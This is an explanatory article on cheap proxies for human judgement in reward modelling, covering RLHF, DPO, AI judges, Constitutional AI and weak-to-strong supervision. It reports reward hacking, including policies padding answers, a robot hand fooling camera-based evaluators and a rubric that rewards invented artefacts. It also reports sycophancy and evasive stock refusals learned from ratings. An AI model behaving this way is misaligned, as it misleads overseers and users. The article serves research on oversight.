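# Biased but low-variance proxies for human preferences in reward modelling and oversight

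## Bias, variance and the cost of human judgement

A proxy for human preferences is any signal that developers of AI systems use in place of considered human judgement because it is cheaper, faster or more consistent. A paid rater's quick verdict, a click on a thumbs-up button and a score from another model are all proxies for the *target judgement*, which is what the people concerned would conclude about an output if they had enough time, enough information and knowledge of its consequences. Developers need judgements to steer training and later to check the results, but they cannot collect the target judgement thousands of times for either purpose.

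A proxy's error consists of *variance*, which comes from chance and shrinks as more data is collected, and *bias*, which more data does not reduce. Human raters contradict one another and sometimes themselves, so their labels have high variance. An AI judge, meaning a language model that compares or scores responses in a person's place, is more consistent, but its errors tend to be in the same direction. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. The claim that human data is noisy is better supported than the claim that it has low bias.

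Price makes the choice pressing. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Human labels are also slow to collect. He describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early data because of poor quality, and they need to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

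### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that already follows instructions. Raters see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal response themselves. Each recorded choice is called a *preference comparison*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update and recommends checking. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date, longer and more careful, but the comparison doesn't record which of these qualities decided the choice.

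A *reward model* turns a pile of such records into a score for any response. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model links these scores to the raters' choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all comparisons. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish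 an absolute level of quality.

In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues work through, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between features. If raters prefer longer responses, length gets a positive weight, and a larger dataset makes the estimate of that weight more precise without moving it closer to zero.

Next comes the reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting:

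maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training began. The KL divergence between them is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when both assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never have produced. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The divergence is also the usual measure of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard training has pushed the policy to score well on the proxy. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the template for this recipe, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

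Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for r gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and substitution into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that needs only the comparisons, the policy and the frozen copy:

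−log σ(β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)])

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The policy now doubles as its own reward model. Whatever lean the raters had goes straight into it.

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights. The model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was before, so the KL divergence from the original model is at most log n, or about 2.8 for n = 16. This limit makes best-of-n a mild form of optimisation pressure, and researchers often use it as a baseline for reinforcement learning.

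### Weighing bias against variance

Mean squared error is the usual measure of how much bias should count against a cheap, low-variance signal, and it takes a few lines to derive.

Let t be the true value of some quantity, such as the share of prompts on which the target judgement would favour model A over model B. Let T be an estimate of t from a sample of labels. If someone repeated the whole data collection many times, T would vary around its own average, E[T]. The error in any one repetition is

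T − t = (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − t)

The bracket T − E[T] is the luck of that particular sample. The bracket E[T] − t is the bias, a fixed number b. Now square both sides and average over the repetitions. The cross term, 2b(T − E[T]), averages to zero because luck averages to zero by construction. This leaves

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Its square root is the typical error, in the same units as the estimate.

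The average of n independent labels has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of a single label. Unbiased human labels therefore have a mean squared error of v/n. For a biased sample so large that chance no longer matters, the mean squared error is simply b². The human labels are the better buy once v/n falls below b², which gives a break-even rule:

n > v / b²

The required number of human labels, n, does not depend on their price, which only determines whether a given budget can cover them. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the AI judge's bias, halving that bias quadruples the number of human labels needed to beat the judge.

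Suppose a team compares two models by win rate, the share of comparisons that model A wins. Human labels cost $1 each, and we assume for now that they are unbiased. AI labels cost $0.01 each, and the AI judge's win rate is off by 4 percentage points. Each label is a win or a loss, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, which is about 0.25 when the models are close. The break-even point, where the variance of the human estimate equals the AI judge's squared bias, is 0.25 / 0.04², or about 156 human labels.

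| Budget | Human labels | Typical error (points) | AI labels | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25 | 10.0 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| $100 | 100 | 5.0 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| $400 | 400 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 4.0 |
| $2,500 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 250,000 | 4.0 |

Raising spending from $100 to $400 halves the error of the human estimate but barely changes the AI judge's error, which was already nearly all bias. At $10 a label, the upper end of Lambert's figures, break-even costs about $1,560, and a team comparing dozens of model versions may never spend that much on each pair. Break-even takes fewer labels when one model wins much more often than the other. At a true win rate of 90 per cent, the label variance drops to 0.09 and 56 human labels are enough.

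Often the team only wants to know which of two models is better. A biased judge is good enough for that when the better model's true win rate is above 50 per cent by more than the judge's bias. Suppose model A truly wins 55 per cent of comparisons and the judge is biased by 4 points towards model B, so A's measured win rate settles around 51 per cent. With 10,000 labels from the judge, the chance error is half a point, and A comes out ahead about 98 times in 100. With 100 human labels, the chance error is 5 points, and A comes out ahead only about 84 times in 100. But if A's true win rate is 52 per cent, its measured rate under the same judge settles around 48 per cent. The judge then favours the wrong model at practically any budget, while 100 human labels still favour the right one about two times in three.

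This argument assumes that the judge's bias is 4 points, but a team seldom knows its judge's bias in advance. Measuring it requires human labels, and a small sample of them can also be used to correct the bias.

### What human labels get wrong

The example favoured the human labels by assuming they had no bias. The phrase "noisy human data" is used loosely for random slips, lasting disagreement between people and errors that most raters share. More data helps much more with some of these than with others.

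Random error is the mildest kind. A rater misreads a sentence or presses the wrong button, and the chance of this varies with the circumstances. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats each piece of feedback as conditional on a "feedback state" that includes the rater's knowledge and exhaustion and what the interface shows. Given enough labels, slips that affect both responses equally don't change which response wins, but they do pull the win rate towards 50 per cent. If raters press the wrong button one time in ten, a true win rate of 60 per cent comes out as 58 per cent, however large the sample. Fatigue may do more harm, because a tired rater who stops reading closely and judges by length or tone makes systematic errors.

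Raters can also disagree persistently without anyone making a mistake. Some people want a short answer and others want a full one, and asking them again next week gives the same split. A population with 60 per cent firmly for one response and 40 per cent firmly for the other looks the same in pooled data as one in which everyone wavers and picks the first response six times in ten. The Bradley–Terry formula assigns both the same score difference, about 0.4. Adding raters reduces the error from this disagreement, whereas extra labels from the same raters do not help much. If raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a panel of ten leaves an error of about 3 points even after each member has judged thousands of pairs, while a panel of a hundred reduces it to 1 point.

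Metz and colleagues remark that a true reward function may not exist where judgement rests on subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as with matters of taste. For such questions, the best target is the share of a particular population that would prefer each response, and bias is undefined until someone specifies that population.

The break-even rule penalises systematic error. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, points out that annotators can all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken. Sometimes they share a flaw in reasoning or overlook the same evidence, and sometimes vague instructions lead them to evaluate a slightly different task from the one the developer intended. High agreement among raters is therefore evidence of low variance but gives little information about bias.

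Annotators can also share a bias towards confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) analysed human ratings of language-model outputs and found that annotators preferred more assertive ones, while their overall preference scores under-represented factual errors and inconsistency. It also offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models disproportionately assertive. It suggests, among other remedies, using a curated pool of trained and incentivised annotators, and having several annotators rate each item, with careful aggregation of their ratings. Training might teach annotators to discount a confident tone. Simple averaging reduces random errors, but it cannot remove a preference for confidence that all the annotators share.

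Lambert also lists verbosity, formatting habits, a disproportionate influence of the opening words, and sycophancy (flattery of users or excessive agreement with their stated beliefs) among rater biases. He considers verbosity and formatting easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. The evidence on length is mixed. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no preference for longer responses in its feedback data. Such a preference probably depends on the particular raters and their instructions, so developers have to measure it afresh in each dataset. The same paper illustrates how hard it is to catch a bias that raters share. Its check on ratings used the rounded average of three annotators' scores as the gold label, which is a sensible way to suppress slips but preserves any error the three had in common.

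People who train an agent by praising or scolding it also tend to give much more positive feedback than negative. *Bridging the Gap* notes that this may lead the agent to avoid its goal. The agent can score higher by continuing to collect praise along the way than by reaching the goal.

Raters who want the right outcome can also misjudge what happened because they cannot see it clearly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 simulation in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the system when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to have closed around it.

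Lang and Forré put this into a formula. The true value of a run is a sum over its features:

G = Σ λ(ω) · R(ω)

where λ(ω) is how strongly feature ω is present and R(ω) is how much the person likes it. The person's feedback has the same form and the same likings, but in place of λ(ω) it uses ε(ω), the strength that the person *believes* to be present. The error is therefore Σ (ε(ω) − λ(ω)) · R(ω), and it is zero only if the mistaken beliefs cancel or concern things the person does not care about. A thousand further evaluators at the same camera angle would mostly add the same error again.

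A partial view is one of three obstacles that Lang and Forré describe. A person may also see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, or understand every feature but be unable to express their own values as a number. Comparisons ease only the last difficulty, since choosing between two options requires no number. The other two are likely to grow as systems become more capable. As a remedy, Lang and Forré explore modelling what the evaluator believed the system did and applying the feedback to that behaviour, so that praise for the robot hand would count as praise for grasping. Their work is theoretical, and they concede that nobody can model human beliefs exactly. Much of their work is about how far an approximate model would suffice.

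A bias in the human labels changes the break-even rule. If their bias is h, their mean squared error is v/n + h², and they beat the AI judge only when

n > v / (b² − h²)

If the AI judge is 4 points off and the human labels are 3 points off, the break-even point rises from 156 labels to about 357. If the human labels are also 4 points off, no number of them is enough to break even. Developers normally measure an AI judge's error against human labels, so they miss any error that the judge and the raters share.

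### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. For example, longer answers may well be better on average in ordinary writing, because people who know more have more to say. If training rewards length, a policy can produce longer answers without any gain in knowledge, and length is then no longer a good sign of quality. The same can happen to any proxy that is merely correlated with the target judgement. It may be quite accurate on the outputs that existed when someone checked it, but much less accurate on the outputs that result from training against it. Lambert regards the problem as permanent in RLHF, since the reward model is a learned stand-in for what users want.

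The exact solution of the penalised objective shows how much a small bias can grow. Suppose the starting model writes two equally good responses equally often, and raters choose the longer one 55 per cent of the time. The reward model will fit a score difference of log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. With β = 1, the best policy writes the longer response 55 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e², and it writes the longer response 88 per cent of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 98 per cent of the time. Collecting more comparisons would only confirm the score difference of 0.2. Real differences in quality grow by the same factor, so early in training the policy may well gain more from them than it loses to the bias. Researchers have measured when the losses begin to exceed the gains by running experiments in which a fixed scoring model stands in for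 the target judgement.

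## AI judges in place of human raters

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human rater who compares two responses and picks one. These comparisons train the reward model, and the rest of the training is unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a human rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with the probability that an AI judge does. The replacement helps only if the bias it introduces does less harm than the noise it removes.

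### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. For each answer, they drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked the model to criticise the answer under that principle, then rewrite it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first named an app. After criticising that answer on grounds of privacy and the law, it advised against the idea. The researchers collected four successive rewrites per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, adding ordinary helpful answers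 to keep it useful.

In the second stage, a model took the rater's place. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model* received them as options (A) and (B), along with one of the principles, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers rescaled the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" to sum to one, so a close call entered the training data as, say, 0.55 against 0.45. These soft labels gave much better results than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, so the researchers clamped them between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the policy from learning extreme responses.

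AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness. A single reward model was trained on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the raters who supplied those labels had rewarded evasive answers, and the human-trained policy had learned to give stock refusals. For the new comparison, Anthropic told evaluators to favour responses in which the assistant explained its objections over ones in which it evaded the question. Anthropic had not given the earlier raters that instruction, but had set out to make the AI-trained assistant non-evasive. The result is therefore good evidence that human labels can be badly biased, but weaker evidence that an AI judge would beat human raters who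 followed the same principles.

The AI labels had their own bias, which appeared under optimisation pressure. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added boilerplate, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. An advantage of AI feedback is that a developer who spots a bias can change the instructions and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone.

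### A direct comparison with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) came much closer than Bai and colleagues had to comparing human and AI labels on equal terms. The Google researchers chose three tasks that already had human comparisons: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. An AI judge, the large version of Google's PaLM 2 model, labelled the same pairs. The researchers then trained one reward model and one policy on the human labels, and another of each on the AI labels, all from the smallest version of PaLM 2.

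To label a pair of summaries, the researchers gave the judge a description of a good summary, the original post and both candidates, and had it write an explanation of which candidate was better. They appended this explanation to the prompt, asked for a "1" or a "2", and recorded the probability of each. They then repeated the procedure with the candidates in reverse order and averaged the results.

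Human evaluators ranked the outputs of the finished policies or, for harmlessness, rated each one separately. The baseline in each task was the same small model without preference training. Because people often favour longer text, Lee and colleagues also estimated what each result would have been if the outputs had been equally long.

| Human verdict | As measured | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
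| Summaries: AI-trained beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-trained beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI-trained beats human-trained | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI-trained beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human-trained beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI-trained beats human-trained | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |
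| Harmless responses: human-trained | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI-trained | 88% | 91% |

The head-to-head win rates on summaries and helpful dialogue did not differ significantly from 50 per cent. The evaluation used about 2,000 sets of responses in total, so it could have missed a difference of a few points. The AI-trained policy was clearly ahead on harmlessness.

Correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage that each preference-trained policy had over the baseline. Both policies wrote summaries averaging over 160 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Some of that lost advantage may have reflected real quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But if human raters, the AI judge and the final evaluators all overvalue length, the two policies will tie, and the tie won't reveal the shared bias.

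Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, including the second pass in reverse order, and a human label $0.67. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human label costs more than a hundred times as much as an AI label, up from about ten times.

Agreement with individual human labels turns out to be a rather poor guide to which judge will train the better policy. Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on AI labels (79 against 74 per cent on summaries, 76 against 68 per cent on helpful dialogue), yet the finished policies were about equally good. Among AI-trained reward models for summaries, the one whose labels came from a simple prompt predicted human choices better than the one whose labels came from a detailed prompt, but evaluators preferred the summaries of the detailed-prompt policy 59 per cent of the time.

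Some of the error also comes from training a reward model on the judge's comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested a variant called direct RLAIF, in which the smallest PaLM 2 model scored each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time to those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's comparisons. Lee and colleagues suspect that the learned reward model loses information about the judge's preferences and becomes outdated as the policy changes.

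### How noisy human comparisons are

Lambert's rule of thumb from the previous section, that human data has high noise and low bias while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, can now be tested. In the same chapter of his book, *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert adds that human data is harder to collect and filter but gives a very reliable signal once someone has done so.

Human raters disagree often enough to support the claim that their judgements are very noisy. If two raters chose at random between two responses, they would agree 50 per cent of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement rates of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6 per cent among OpenAI's labellers. Lee and colleagues cite 73 to 77 per cent for OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

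These rates imply a good deal of individual error. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If raters agree with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, their error rate e is about 16 per cent, and at 63 per cent agreement it is about 25 per cent. A perfect judge would therefore match the individual labels of OpenAI's raters only 84 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues' best judge matched human labels on 78 per cent of summary pairs. They compare this favourably with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people, but the comparison favours the judge because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

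Other evidence comes from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons (HH), the dataset behind the two dialogue tasks. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) counted how many of eight highly ranked reward models agreed with the human label on each pair. None agreed with 7.1 per cent of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 18.7 per cent, so over a quarter of the labels had little or no support. All eight agreed with 37.1 per cent. In one pair where all eight disagreed with the label, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response gave a list that included a dog bed and toys, but the rater preferred the other, which suggested talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed.

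The committee is itself a proxy. Such models typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback, which Lambert describes as the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. If the models learned an AI judge's preferences, the committee could treat a label as unreliable simply because the AI judge would have chosen differently, even if the label expressed a real human preference. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three new annotators re-examine 160 pairs. The annotators agreed with the original label more often when more of the models did, which suggests that the committee was detecting real errors. In some cases, all eight models and most of the annotators rejected the original label, and Yeh and colleagues attributed 64 per cent of these to plain mislabelling. The annotators also found both responses bad in many harmlessness pairs, but the original data had no category for that judgement.

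Wang and colleagues found a similar proportion by a different method. They trained ten reward models on the HH human labels, and for about 25 per cent of the pairs, the models' average score favoured the response that the human rater had rejected. The models were not trained on AI labels, so preferences learned from an AI judge cannot explain the result. Some of the disagreement must come from the models' own mistakes, but reversing the labels on the most doubtful fifth of the data improved a new reward model. However, GPT-4 had cleaned the validation data, so the test of that improvement was not independent of AI judges.

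These measurements do not support the other part of the claim, that human data has low bias. A committee of reward models trained on human labels will not reveal errors the raters share. The raters' preference for assertive answers, described earlier, and the evasiveness in Anthropic's data both suggest that the bias can be considerable.

### How biased AI judges are

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 judges for 12 biases. The researchers took pairs of responses with human preference labels and added a cue that should not affect the verdict. In the length test, for example, a language model padded the worse response and trimmed the better one while keeping their content much the same. A second model checked most of the altered pairs, and the researchers discarded those where it no longer rated the better response higher. They then counted how many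 of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Worse response longer | Worse response better formatted | Worse response shown first | Prompt claims a majority for the worse response | All 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
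| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 35.2% |

The strongest judges here, which date from 2025, do far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but have different weaknesses. Padding misled o4-mini in 30 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent, whereas good formatting misled Claude more often. A developer who switches judges may therefore replace one bias with another.

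These percentages overstate the bias somewhat because they count only verdicts that changed from right to wrong. Some changed from wrong to right, which the cue cannot explain, since it always favoured the worse response. Across all the tests, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy. On the same measure, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo over 21. Zhou and colleagues' statistical test rules out random changes, equally likely in either direction, as the sole explanation for any of these three results, but many of the best judges' changes are probably due to instability.

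A judge with a small net loss in a test like this may still be unsafe to train against. The test contains each cue in a fixed amount, but training can amplify it. A policy can also learn to pad its answers if the judge has a 30 per cent weakness for padding, even when the average over 12 cues is only 12 per cent.

Lambert reports that several studies have found self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. This bias is not among the 12 cues. It matters most when a developer uses a judge to compare its own model with a competitor's, or to train a model that already writes like the judge. Giving all candidates identical prompts and formatting does not remove the bias, because the judge can still respond to the style of the text.

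AI judges are also noisier than the rule suggests. Without random sampling, a judge gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, but a trivial change to the prompt can reverse that answer. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that score one answer higher when grading the answers separately but pick the other in a direct comparison. In Lee and colleagues' tests, agreement with human labels on summaries ranged from 70 to 78 per cent depending on the prompt's wording and the number of examples in it. A developer normally settles on one wording and uses it for every label, so the effect of that wording becomes part of the bias.

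Larger models are not always better judges. Yang and colleagues measured 73 per cent agreement with human annotations on a test set for Qwen2.5-72B and 65 per cent for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Their own 8-billion-parameter judge, trained to ignore order, length and formatting, reached 77 per cent, up from 70 before that training. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found specialised judges more vulnerable to irrelevant cues than general-purpose models, perhaps because the specialised judges they tested were mostly older and small. Lambert finds that published training recipes rarely use specialised judges, and considers such judges mostly unnecessary because developers already train their leading models extensively for judging.

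### Why asking the judge again does not help much

Taking a majority vote among human raters works well as long as their errors are independent. If each rater is wrong 16 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 7 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 3 per cent.

An AI judge's repeated verdicts are not independent, because they share the same biases. For example, a judge might assess 80 of 100 pairs on their merits and get each right 90 per cent of the time, but be misled by formatting on the other 20 and get each right only 10 per cent of the time. A single verdict per pair would be right 74 per cent of the time on average. A majority over many verdicts per pair would settle at 80 per cent, because the judge would get all of the first 80 pairs right and all of the other 20 wrong. Further repetition would not improve accuracy, because the random error would already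 be gone.

Lee and colleagues tested whether averaging several verdicts from an AI judge improves its agreement with human labels on summaries. A single verdict without random sampling agreed with the labels 78.0 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 randomly sampled verdicts lowered agreement to 76.2 per cent with a little randomness and to 72.8 per cent with a lot, apparently because the sampled reasoning was worse. Agreement differed by at most 0.4 points between 4 samples and 16. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five sampled chains of reasoning, so the effect depends on the model and the task, but neither result suggests that developers can gain much accuracy by averaging.

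Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results helps because reversing the order changes the sign of the position bias. Let q be the judge's preference for response A on its merits, p the bonus for whichever response comes first, and ℓ the bonus A gets for being longer. The judge's total preference for A is q + p + ℓ when A comes first and q − p + ℓ when it comes second, so the average is q + ℓ. The position bonus cancels, but the length bonus remains because A is longer in either order.

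Judging each pair in both orders is worth the extra call. When the order was swapped, the large PaLM 2 still chose the same position for 18 per cent of Lee and colleagues' pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so for 56 per cent, nearly always the second. Bai and colleagues similarly varied their instructions, and found that drawing a different principle for each label made the reward model more robust than using the same one throughout. Developers need evidence from outside the judge, such as a small sample of human labels, to correct a bias that stays the same under every such variation.

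### What developers do now

Developers publish little about where their preference data comes from, but Lambert's book, dated September 2026, is a useful guide to what they do disclose. Lambert reports that AI-generated comparisons perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage. They may have unpublished evidence of its value, or they may be collecting it as a precaution. Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives finer control over models in real products.

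NVIDIA is the clearest documented case of mixing human and AI feedback. Lambert describes pipelines that combine human comparisons from the data vendor Scale AI with feedback from language models, citing the reports on Nemotron Nano 3, Nemotron-Cascade and the Llama-Nemotron reasoning models. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI in its Claude models. The division of labour is clearer for other kinds of data. Models now write most of the example answers used in fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still create the benchmarks and the correct answers.

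The main change since late 2024 is the spread of *rubrics*, which are lists of written criteria for a particular prompt. A model grades each response against these criteria. Developers use rubrics for reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer. Lambert reports meaningful improvements in scientific reasoning and factuality, and researchers have extended the method to instruction following, long-form writing and research agents that compile reports.

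A language model usually writes the rubric too. Under one prompt that Lambert reproduces, the model writes 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, based on a reference answer. Essential, important and optional criteria have weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2. In a simple scheme, the reward is the sum of the weights for the criteria a response meets and the mistakes it makes. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1, a response that meets the first two but makes a mistake worth −2 scores 6 out of a possible 9.

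Rubrics probably reduce some of the biases measured above, since a judge that has to decide whether a response states the conservation of energy has less opportunity to reward its formatting. They also move some of the bias into the choice of criteria. Another of Lambert's examples is a rubric for grading responses to a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts from different cultures. Its hard rules include the number of artefacts, which is easy to check, and whether the response conveys intrigue and mystery, which is a matter of taste. None of the hard rules requires the artefacts to exist, and accuracy appears only in a criterion about communicating clearly, so a policy trained on this rubric could earn nearly full marks for describing five appealing artefacts that it made up.

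### Where AI labels can replace human ones

The case for replacing human raters entirely is strongest for short summaries and ordinary chat, where Lee and colleagues had human evaluators compare the finished policies and found no clear loss. It is also strong for harmlessness, if a developer can write down what counts as harmful. In both settings, the text contains everything the judge needs to assess, and the hurried human rater it would replace is wrong perhaps one time in six. For teams with little money, Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first.

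Lee and colleagues tested small policies at a single chosen stage of training, so their results do not show how human and AI labels compare under heavier optimisation. Their evaluators were ordinary raters who gave quick verdicts rather than the target judgement. Once Lee and colleagues corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement on a fourth dataset. They also advise that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

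Agreement between an AI judge and human raters is also least informative when neither knows enough to judge. If neither can find the flaw in a long proof, both may prefer the version that sounds more confident, and a developer who compares their ratings will see reassuringly high agreement even though both missed the flaw.

Lambert says that no study has focused on the right balance of human and AI feedback across broader domains. Early studies that found it adequate to replace human feedback entirely with AI feedback tended to evaluate models on chat alone. Later studies added other tests, including some reasoning tasks, and got the best results by sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to an AI judge.

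## Dividing a labelling budget between weak and expert labels

A team has to decide how to divide its labelling budget between *weak labels*, which are cheap but often wrong, and *expert labels*, which are costly but which developers treat as correct. If an expert label costs ten times as much as a weak one, buying 100 expert labels means giving up 1,000 weak ones. The team can use the break-even rule in the first section to make this choice for a single estimate, such as a win rate, where bias in the labels directly biases the result. Label bias does less harm in training, because a large model may already have learned most of a task from its pretraining text and can end up more accurate than the labels used to fine-tune it.

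### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, demonstrated this effect at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They fine-tuned the small model (the teacher) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model (the student) on those weak labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

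gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student scores 75 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model.

The student can do better than its teacher because the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the task. Burns and colleagues trained students of different sizes to imitate the teacher, and the larger ones reproduced fewer of its mistakes. But with infinite weak data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake and do no better than the teacher. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong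 Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the weak model has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model should not train on its labels for too long.

In one of their smaller experiments, Burns and colleagues combined weak and correct labels. They first used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a frozen model's activations, and it averaged 72 per cent accuracy. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. Fine-tuning on weak labels had apparently changed the activations so that a linear classifier could make better use of the correct labels.

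### Three spending regimes

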